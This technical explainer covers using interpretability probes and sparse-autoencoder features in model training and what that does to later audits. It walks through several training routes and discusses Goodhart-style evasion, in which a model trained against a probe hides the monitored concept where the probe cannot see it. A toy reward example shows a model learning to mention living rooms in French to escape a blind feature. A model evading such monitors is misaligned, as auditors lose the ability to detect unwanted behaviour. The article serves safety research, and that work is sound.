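# Using interpretability features to train AI models: how it works and what it does to later audits

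## What features and probes are, and the ways they enter training

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this through a vast number of intermediate calculations whose meaning nobody designed. Interpretability is the field that studies these calculations. Its tools can turn some of the intermediate numbers into readable scores, such as the probability that an answer contains an invented fact or that a request is part of a cyberattack. Developers have mostly used these scores to monitor and audit models after training. Researchers now also use them during training to help determine how the model changes. An auditor may later need the same score, but training may have changed how reliable it is.

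### Activations and features

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes the token's activation h, a vector of d numbers. In modern models, d is in the thousands.

A single number, or neuron, mostly does not stand for one concept, though researchers first hoped it would. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore turned to directions, which are fixed patterns across all d numbers. A feature is a direction, or a unit in some learned dictionary of directions, that researchers take to stand for a concept. In a toy example with three neurons, *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, averages the activations from many texts about cats, gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), and treats that as the cat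 direction.

This assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines it as the claim that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that a concept's intensity is the length of its vector. If "chair" were (0, 0.9, 0.1), a text about a cat on a chair would give a vector near (0.8, 0.9, 0.45). The weak version of the hypothesis holds that some concepts work this way, and the success of the tools described below supports it. The strong version holds that all concepts do, and researchers have found models for which it is false.

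A second hypothesis, superposition, explains how a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. In a plane, three directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap, and activating one partly activates another. This overlap does little harm when few features are active at once, so a model can fit in far more features than it has dimensions. This is also why its individual neurons seem to respond to a mix of concepts.

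### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether a concept is present. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of d weights, b is a number, w·h multiplies w and h entry by entry and adds the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. If w = (3, 0, 2) and b = −1.5, the cat activation (0.8, 0, 0.35) gives w·h = 2.4 + 0.7 = 3.1. Adding b gives 1.6, so p = σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83. For an unrelated activation (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the total is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so p ≈ 0.31.

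To fit a probe, researchers collect texts with labels (this one is about cats, that one is not), run the model on them, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The language model's own weights do not change. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses this form, with one probe per layer to predict whether a hazard is present. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages w·h over all the tokens of a prompt and flags the prompt when the average passes a threshold. This work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now screen for cyber misuse in the company's Gemini models. Running a probe adds only a small sum, because the model has already computed the activations.

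The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a concept and labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, and people work out afterwards what the features stand for. It has two halves:

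- The encoder turns the activation into a code: f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code has one entry per feature and many more entries than h has.
- The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation: ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each feature owns one direction, and the decoder adds up those directions in the amounts that the code specifies.

Training the SAE minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·Σ|f_i|. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation h and the copy ĥ. The second adds a penalty of α for every unit of feature activity, which pushes most entries of the code to zero.

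A two-dimensional example with three features shows the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Suppose the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), both decoder biases are zero, and h = (1.2, 1.7). The encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases 0, 0 and −0.08. The three sums are −0.5, −0.1 and 2.0, and ReLU turns them into the sparse code (0, 0, 2). The decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which differs from h by 0.1 in one coordinate. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21. The code (1.2, 1.7, 0) would reproduce h exactly, but its loss is higher, at 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29, because it uses two features with a larger sum. A larger α makes codes sparser and copies less accurate, as Shu and colleagues note. A common variant removes the sparsity penalty and keeps only the K largest entries.

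Real dictionaries can be very large. Sharkey and colleagues cite one for OpenAI's GPT-4 with 16 million entries. The features have no names at first, so people or other language models name them by looking at the texts that activate them most. Shu and colleagues list several examples, including a feature for sycophantic praise in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and one in GPT-4 for the idea that humans have flaws. Each name is a hypothesis about the feature, and a wrong name does not change how the feature is computed.

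Any score that someone computes from activations, whether with a probe or an SAE feature, is a readout.

### How developers train a language model

A model first learns to predict an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, mostly with the three methods below. All three adjust the model's weights by gradient descent. A loss function summarises the model's performance as a single number, the loss, and the gradient gives how fast the loss changes with each weight. The optimiser (the program that updates the weights) then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

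Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers written by people or another model. For each token in an example, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Training raises the probability of everything in the example, including unintended habits of style.

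Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers, only a way to score the model's own. The model samples several answers to a prompt x, each answer y gets a reward r(x, y), and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard objective: maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The best possible solution has a simple form,

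π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and π* the ideal trained one. If two answers start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0, then with β = 0.5 the better one ends at a probability of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. With β = 2 it ends at only 0.62, because the penalty holds the model closer to where it began.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked one answer as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, solves the formula above for the reward, which is β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels when they are compared. The loss for a pair is therefore −log σ(β × [gain of the chosen answer − gain of the rejected one]), where an answer's gain is the change in its log-probability since training began. At the start both gains are zero and the loss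 is 0.69. If the chosen answer's gain is 2, the rejected answer's gain is −3 and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47. DPO needs only stored pairs and their labels, without a separate reward model or fresh sampling.

### The routes by which a readout can enter

A reward is a single number and a preference label is a single bit, and each combines many qualities. Bhalla and colleagues formalise this by treating the reward as a sum of log-scores for separate, statistically independent concepts, such as helpfulness, honesty or an enthusiastic tone. Under these assumptions, the ideal trained model is the starting model multiplied by every concept's score, each raised to the power 1/β. If human raters preferred enthusiastic answers, enthusiasm gets its own factor whether or not anyone wanted it. A readout for one concept lets developers adjust that concept's factor alone, and they can apply it at several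 points in training. An important technical difference between these points is whether the optimiser receives a gradient through the readout, which lets it calculate how to change the activations to change the score.

**Choosing data.** A developer scores all the candidate data, drops or downweights the examples, passages or tokens where an unwanted concept is strong, and then trains as usual. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features this way to pick data for instruction-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on prompts and model answers. The optimiser receives no gradient through the readout. If the scores come from an earlier model and stay fixed, changes in the new model's activations can't alter them.

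**Labelling preferences.** Here the readout replaces the human rater's judgement. If a probe for invented facts scores two answers 0.83 and 0.31, the second is labelled as preferred and DPO trains on the pair. The label is fixed before the optimiser uses it, so again no gradient passes through the probe. Bhalla and colleagues describe a similar method that keeps the human labels and subtracts a multiple of the concept's score inside the DPO loss. When that score comes from a fixed model and stored answers, it is also a constant.

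**Adding a term to the loss.** The developer trains on L_task + λp, where p is the probe's output on the model's current activations and λ sets the strength. This is the only route on which the full gradient flows through the readout. The probe's weights can stay frozen while the gradient passes back through it into the model. For a linear probe, the gradient of p with respect to the activation h is p(1 − p)·w. In the cat example, it is 0.14 × (3, 0, 2) = (0.42, 0, 0.28), which gives the exact proportion in which to lower the first and third numbers. Moving the activation by −0.2w, to (0.2, 0, −0.05), cuts the score from 0.83 to 0.27.

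**Editing activations or gradients.** The developer can intervene on a feature while the model trains, instead of scoring it. Ablation removes the component of h along the feature's direction v (scaled to length 1): h′ = h − (h·v)v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (1.2, 1.7) from the SAE example, h·v is 2.08 and ablation leaves (−0.048, 0.036). The model then has to learn the task without that feature. Steering adds a multiple of v instead. To reduce a trait, the developer steers *towards* it during training and removes the added vector at the end. The vector already supplies the trait during training, so the weights need not change much to produce it. A third variant leaves the activations alone and removes the component along v from the gradient before the update. The interpretability company Goodfire's long-term programme is to intervene on training to change what a model learns.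 In all three variants a gradient still flows through the model, though after ablation it has no component along v. However, the objective contains no readout score for the optimiser to lower.

**Giving rewards.** In reinforcement learning, the readout s can be the reward or part of it, for instance r′ = r − λs. The optimiser receives only a number for each answer, with no information about which activations would have raised it. Developers must also choose which model's activations the probe reads. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to correct its own false claims, using reward probes that run on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, because the probes never read its own activations.

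*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, separates the loss, reward and editing routes in much the same way. It adds that each route involves a choice of whether to refit the readout at intervals during training. The researcher considers refitting more worrying than keeping a frozen probe, because it applies pressure against the concept being readable by any probe of that kind. Reward sends no gradient through the probe, but people disagree about how much this protects it. The researcher expects reward to be gentler on a probe than a loss term, but grants that nobody knows by how much. A commenter under the essay expects the reverse, because a gradient through one probe would probably spoil only that probe, while reward could favour changes that spoil many. The discussion also includes the observation that a conventional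 reward model is itself close to a linear probe on a network's last layer, and that developers have already trained against such models for years.

### The worry and its history

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. A readout is one such measure. Researchers fit a probe to activations from a model that hasn't yet been trained against it, so the probe's weights reflect what accompanied the concept in that model. The toy cat probe gives zero weight to the second coordinate, so activations of (0.2, 0.9, −0.05) and (0.2, 0, −0.05) both score 0.27. If the model stores "cat" in that coordinate after training, the probe can't detect it there.

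The task itself encourages such a move. *The Story So Far* explains that a model that must still predict texts about cats does better if it keeps information about cats somewhere, so penalizing one direction leaves an incentive to use another. Routes without a gradient are also affected. A developer who keeps only the examples with the best scores will disproportionately keep those the probe gets wrong.

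Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the best-known version of this warning in 2022, as item 27 in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In the text MIRI now publishes, he argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concludes: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He does not say how strongly such training selects for each.

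In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a prohibition in an essay titled "The Most Forbidden Technique". Byrnes (2026) quotes its central passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz argues that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on the technique they use to inspect that process, because they rely on that technique to find out when something is wrong. Critics now apply the essay's title to almost any use of model internals in training.

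Byrnes accepts both warnings for the straightforward case, a language model with a readout in its loss or reward. He makes an exception for a design modeled on the human brain, in which reward updates a system of desires but never directly updates the system of beliefs that the readout inspects. Gradients therefore don't undermine the readout. He later added that if the system finds a bad plan by chance and the readout misses it, reward will still reinforce that plan.

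*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* objects to the prohibition more broadly. It argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question. It also argues that the danger should be smaller when the model has an acceptable way to do well on the task, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. If the model can do well only by defeating the readout, the readout must withstand everything the optimiser can find. If there is an acceptable alternative, the readout only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn, which is a much easier requirement to meet. This suggests that a blanket rule covers cases with very different risks. The essay presents the argument as an intuition, and it will remain one until someone tests it on each route.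 Some critics support the prohibition for a separate reason, which is to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as a final test.

### Two separate questions

Much of the argument conflates whether training on a readout improves the model's behaviour with whether the readout still informs an auditor afterwards. An experiment has to measure these separately.

Suppose that 400 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a false claim, and a probe flags 360 of those 400. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe flags only 50 of 1,000 new answers. This drop alone doesn't show whether the model has improved or whether the probe still works, so reviewers check all the new answers by hand. If they find 60 false answers and the probe flagged 45 of them, the model has improved and the probe still works. If they find 380, the model has hardly changed and the probe now misses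 most of the false answers. If they find 60 but the probe flagged only 3 of them, as would be expected by chance, the model has improved but the probe no longer helps an auditor identify false answers.

An old probe may fail because of evasion, a change that lowers its score while the unwanted behaviour remains. It may also fail because of drift, in which the model comes to represent the concept differently without any pressure to escape the probe, as can happen in ordinary training. Researchers can use two other probes to help locate the damage. A held-out probe targets the same concept but was not used in training, so if it fails, the harm has spread beyond the probe the developer used. A retrained probe is a new one that researchers fit to the finished model's activations. If it reaches a high AUROC where the old probe does not, the information is still there and the old probe's weights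 are out of date. If it also fails, the concept has become hard to read with that kind of probe, and the auditor needs a different tool.

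## How faithfully features describe a model before training uses them

A feature readout can be wrong before anyone trains against it. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation may omit the concept, and a feature's label may fit only the few texts someone checked. A concept may be spread across several features when the developer has found only one. A feature may also track a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Once a developer turns a feature into a filter, a loss term or a reward, the optimiser works on the feature with whatever errors it has.

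### Good copies with the wrong features

The loss that trains an SAE rewards a close copy of the activation. Researchers often report closeness as explained variance,

1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy gives 1, and returning the average every time gives 0. Whatever the copy leaves out has no feature, so a developer can't score it.

A high value doesn't show that the SAE has found the model's own directions, because many dictionaries can reproduce the same activations about equally well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once. They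 measured recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, had a feature with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK, which keeps exactly K entries for each token, recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery was possible. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. This bias is a problem for safety work, where the concept of interest is often rare.

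How faithfully features describe a model also depends on the text used to train the SAE. Developers mostly want to train chat models, but researchers train many public SAEs on documents joined end to end and cut into blocks of fixed length, so a token's activation partly reflects the unrelated document before it. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on whole conversations in the chat model's own format. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 21.1% of the resulting features met their standard for high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two versions of the block method.

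### Reproducibility

A second training run may find a different dictionary if many dictionaries reconstruct the activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this depends on the amount of data. They trained four SAE designs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B). They trained each reference SAE on activations from 500 million tokens and the others on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of that stream, with the same settings and number of optimisation steps.

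To compare two dictionaries, they paired the features one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder directions, which determine when a feature fires, and for the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the copy. A feature has a counterpart if its partner is the same in both pairings. It counts as a strict match only if both similarities also exceed 0.7.

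For Gemma-2-2B the results were:

| Tokens | Loss recovered (BatchTopK) | Counterpart found (BatchTopK) | Strict match (BatchTopK) | Strict match (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | reference | reference | reference |

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means the result is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros. The figures in the loss recovered column are for a dictionary of 16,000 features with about 80 active per token. Reconstruction had nearly levelled off by 25 million tokens, while strict matches were still rising steeply at 50 million. The other two models showed the same pattern at lower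 levels. With BatchTopK at 50 million tokens, strict matches were 18% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Pythia-160M.

A feature's counterpart can be a poor substitute when the two don't strictly match. In one pair with middling similarity, the small-data feature responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a highly similar pair, both features responded to comparatives such as "more than".

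The reference is a single run, so these numbers don't show how well two full-size dictionaries would match. Independent runs may also agree less than the table suggests. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which is unlikely among thousands of features unless the runs began from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues summarise earlier work that did vary the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data then learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features are less important, since they contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and fall in groups that span much the same space from run to run.

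A model's "sycophancy feature" may be specific to one SAE run. Before building a training signal on it, a developer can retrain the SAE and look for a strict match, which takes little compute.

### What a label covers

To label a feature, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe it from up to 15 of the texts that activate it most strongly. Another copy of the model then used the description to sort 100 new texts by whether they activate the feature. Of these, 50 activate it at various strengths and 50 are random texts that do not. The description's score is the share of texts sorted correctly.

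This test is good at catching labels that have nothing to do with the feature, but poor at catching labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires only on English mentions of living rooms, and its label is "mentions of living rooms". The 50 texts on which the feature doesn't fire are random, so they will hardly ever include a mention of a living room in French, and the label can score close to 100%.

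Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the single best feature for each of 113 classification tasks and found several whose labels would mislead a developer. One separated Italian subjects from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.78, but it responded to strings of numbers. A third distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. It worked because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. A developer who used that feature to train a model to sound more human could teach it to leave out the final full stop.

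Better label scores don't guarantee better features in other respects. When Ghosh and colleagues chose SAE training data for variety instead of at random, label scores rose in 79% of comparisons, while reconstruction got worse. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) varied how an SAE on Pythia-160M picks its active features. The standard BatchTopK setting gave the best combination of label score and reconstruction, but other settings did better at detecting concepts and keeping each concept in a single feature.

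### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs tend to split a concept into several features. A mathematics feature in a small SAE may become separate algebra and geometry features in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". Such splitting does little harm if a developer finds all the resulting features.

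Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one concept always comes with another, as the word "short" always comes with "starts with S", and it follows from the SAE's loss. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1, s for "starts with S" and t for "short", and let the activation on the word be s + t. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept reconstructs this activation exactly by firing both features at strength 1. With a penalty of α = 0.1 per unit of activity, the total penalty is 0.20. The SAE can reduce this to about 0.14, with an equally exact reconstruction, by pointing its "short" feature along (s + t)/√2 and firing it alone at strength √2. The "starts with S" feature then fires on other S-words but not on "short".

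Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned a feature for the general one that stayed off when the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this set-up.

They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect.) It fired on most S-words but not on "short", which the model can spell and which a plain probe classified correctly. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's S-direction as the main feature's was, but it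 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the S-direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers removed the S-direction from the feature beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This showed that the model was still using the concept, but through a feature that someone looking for it would probably not check.

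Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, describes a typical case in which a feature fires on 95% of the words it should and misses an arbitrary 5%. It also measures partial absorption, in which the general feature still fires but weakly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the absorption score with ten words that start with S. If the main feature misses three of them and more specific features fire instead, the score is 30%.

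Adjusting an SAE's sparsity tends to trade one kind of error for another. Chanin and colleagues found that very sparse SAEs tend to have first-letter features that are usually right when they fire but miss many cases, while denser SAEs catch more cases but also produce more false positives. Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption either. In the ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, average absorption was about 10 percentage points higher with 500 million tokens than with 5 million.

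### Models that have learned nothing

Good scores could come from the text or from the SAE, without any learned computation in the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with versions whose weights they had randomised in different ways. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word.

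The researchers scored labels by showing a language model texts with certain words marked and asking whether the marks fitted the feature's description. The control scored near chance, as expected. For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by other researchers that label scores separated trained from random models with a single layer.

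The features themselves still differed. In randomised models, most responded to one word or a handful of words at every layer, whereas in trained models they became less tied to particular words in later layers. A random network mixes its inputs but keeps much of their structure, so an SAE can find a feature for the word *bank*, which is easy to label. The label score doesn't reflect the more abstract features that a trained model also has. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model learned the labelled concept, let alone whether the model uses it.

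Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a trained model, but froze parts of each SAE at random values. These partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for full SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing, in which researchers change feature values so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

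The baselines in the headline comparison are only partly random. The most successful kind keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. With the decoder completely frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the full SAE in the same comparison, and editing scores fell to about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Learning the directions therefore helps, but detection scores barely changed even with fully random decoder directions (0.70 for both in one setting), probably because some of the more than 70,000 features will match almost any concept by chance. A developer who searches a large dictionary for the feature that best fits a few hundred labelled examples should expect to find a good match, and should test it on new examples.

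### From a feature's presence to its effect

Whether the model uses a feature is a causal question, and answering it means changing the feature and watching the output. With tens of thousands of features this is expensive, so researchers usually estimate the effects first. The estimate, called attribution, takes four steps:

1. Choose a number M that summarises the output, such as how much the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one.
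2. Run the model and record the feature's activation f.
3. Compute the gradient of M with respect to f, written ∂M/∂f. For an SAE feature this is the gradient of M with respect to h, multiplied entry by entry with the feature's decoder direction and added up.
4. Multiply the two. The product f × ∂M/∂f estimates how far M would fall if the feature were zero.

One backward pass through the model gives the estimate for every feature. In a common variant, attribution patching, researchers take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, and multiply the gradient by the difference in activation between the prompts.

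Researchers check this by actually making the change. In ablation, they set the feature to zero and rerun the later layers. In activation patching, they insert its value from the other prompt. Chanin and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back in when they do this, so that the SAE's imperfect copy doesn't itself change the output.

Attribution assumes that M changes linearly with the feature, so its estimate can be badly wrong when M is curved. Suppose M = σ(4f − 4) and the feature has f = 2. M is then 0.98, where the curve is nearly flat and the gradient is only 0.07, so attribution estimates an effect of 2 × 0.07 = 0.14. Ablating the feature lowers M to 0.02, so the true effect is 0.96, almost seven times the estimate. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure and a standard remedy, which is to average the gradients at several points between the two inputs. In this example,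 averaging at f = 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 estimates the effect as 0.97.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced where the error comes from in real models. When an activation changes by δ, the largest part of the error is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M and so measures its curvature, or how its slope changes. Most of this curvature arises in the layers after the component, and hardly any in the component itself. The curvature from the later layers and the component's own curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the component's own curvature made the estimates worse than making no correction.

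The paper's own correction computes the full term with one extra backward pass. Dividing the size of that term by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score. A score near 0 means the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The toy example has a score of 3.9. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

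The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution with patching in two models that control robots. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attribution predicted the largest positive effect for one type of instruction change, but the measured effect was negative.

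Averaging over many prompts doesn't reliably remove attribution patching's error, because much of it is in the same direction each time. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in an illustration on GPT-2 that four components accounted for 80% of the error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another. They therefore measured a few effects exactly and used the errors in those estimates to adjust the rest. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than spending the same computing time checking the largest estimates. For average effects on a factual-recall task, it removed 75% to 79% of the error.

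These measurements cover attention heads, neurons and whole layers. SAE features add another source of curvature, the encoder's cut-off at zero, and Zhang and Wang leave measuring its size to future work. Effects measured one at a time also may not sum to the combined effect when a developer changes many features together. Attribution is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist features, but a developer should confirm each one by ablation before using it to guide training.

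### SAE features against plain probes

A developer who has labelled examples could skip the SAE and fit a probe directly to the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 113 tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B, and replicated the comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

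The researchers chose the best method for each task using separate validation data and recorded its test score, then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. Choosing by test score would have made SAEs look better than they were, because the extra options would have had more chances to score well by luck. When data was plentiful and balanced, the researchers selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

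SAE probes gave no improvement on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs were expected to help more when data is poor, since a dictionary of ready-made concepts should leave less to learn. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example when they were in another language.

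Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs, and the choice of baseline explains some of the disagreement. In their main tests, Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text. When they gave SAE probes each feature's highest value across the text, the probes' win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, accepts this as direct evidence that baselines matter but warns against attributing the whole disagreement to them, because the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and data. Recent work uses stricter controls. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, compares SAE classifiers with probes on the full activation and on 20 randomly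 chosen active features.

SAEs did somewhat better as a way to inspect data. One feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models judged 25% of the labels wrong. On those mislabelled examples, the single feature beat both a 128-feature SAE probe and logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. However, logistic regression could also expose the problem. The remaining advantage of SAEs is mostly convenience, since their features come with descriptions and a classifier built from them has parts that a person can examine one by one.

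This favours using a plain probe as the training signal when the developer can label examples of the concept. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to label.

### What a partly blind feature would teach

One of the 113 tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE had a feature for it with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature fired most strongly in English and not at all in French. Removing less relevant features from the SAE probe raised its score on French by only 0.024, so most of the failure came from the best feature itself.

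Suppose a developer wants a model to stop mentioning living rooms, as a harmless stand-in for a behaviour that matters, and trusts this feature to detect them. The simplest approach is to use the feature to filter the training data. If 900 English passages and 100 French ones mention living rooms, and the filter removes 95% of the English ones and none of the French, 145 passages remain, 100 of them French. A new model trained on the filtered data learns about living rooms mainly from French text.

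Now suppose the developer uses the feature as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Users ask for descriptions of a flat and will accept either language. A description that includes the living room earns 1, and the developer subtracts 2 whenever the feature fires. The total reward is then −1 for an English mention, 1 for a French mention and 0 for no mention. With β = 0.5, the formula for the ideal trained model gives:

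| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the room in English | 45% | 7% |
| Mentions the room in French | 5% | 40% |
| Does not mention the room | 50% | 54% |

The feature's firing rate drops from 45% to 7%, but actual mentions drop only from 50% to 46%. The training has mostly taught the model to answer in French. Learning this required no gradient through the feature, only a higher reward when the feature did not fire.

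The outcome depends on what else the model is rewarded for. If the task gave no reward for including the living room, the same penalty would cut total mentions from 50% to about 10%, although six in seven of the remaining mentions would be in French. The feature misses the same kind of mention in both cases, but in the first case the task rewards the model for making them.

A few translations would have revealed this gap before training began. Gaps left by absorption are harder to anticipate, because nothing about the word "short" distinguishes it from other words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues found the gap for "short" by fitting a plain probe to the same concept and looking for words that the probe detected and the feature missed. A developer can run the same comparison on any feature that has labelled examples.

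## Using features to choose and write training data

Developers can apply a readout to their data before training. They can select examples that together activate many features, write new examples for features the data lacks, or remove examples that score high on an unwanted concept. Researchers mostly select and write data to save effort or improve a model's skills, and they mostly remove data to prevent harmful behaviour.

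### Selecting examples for coverage

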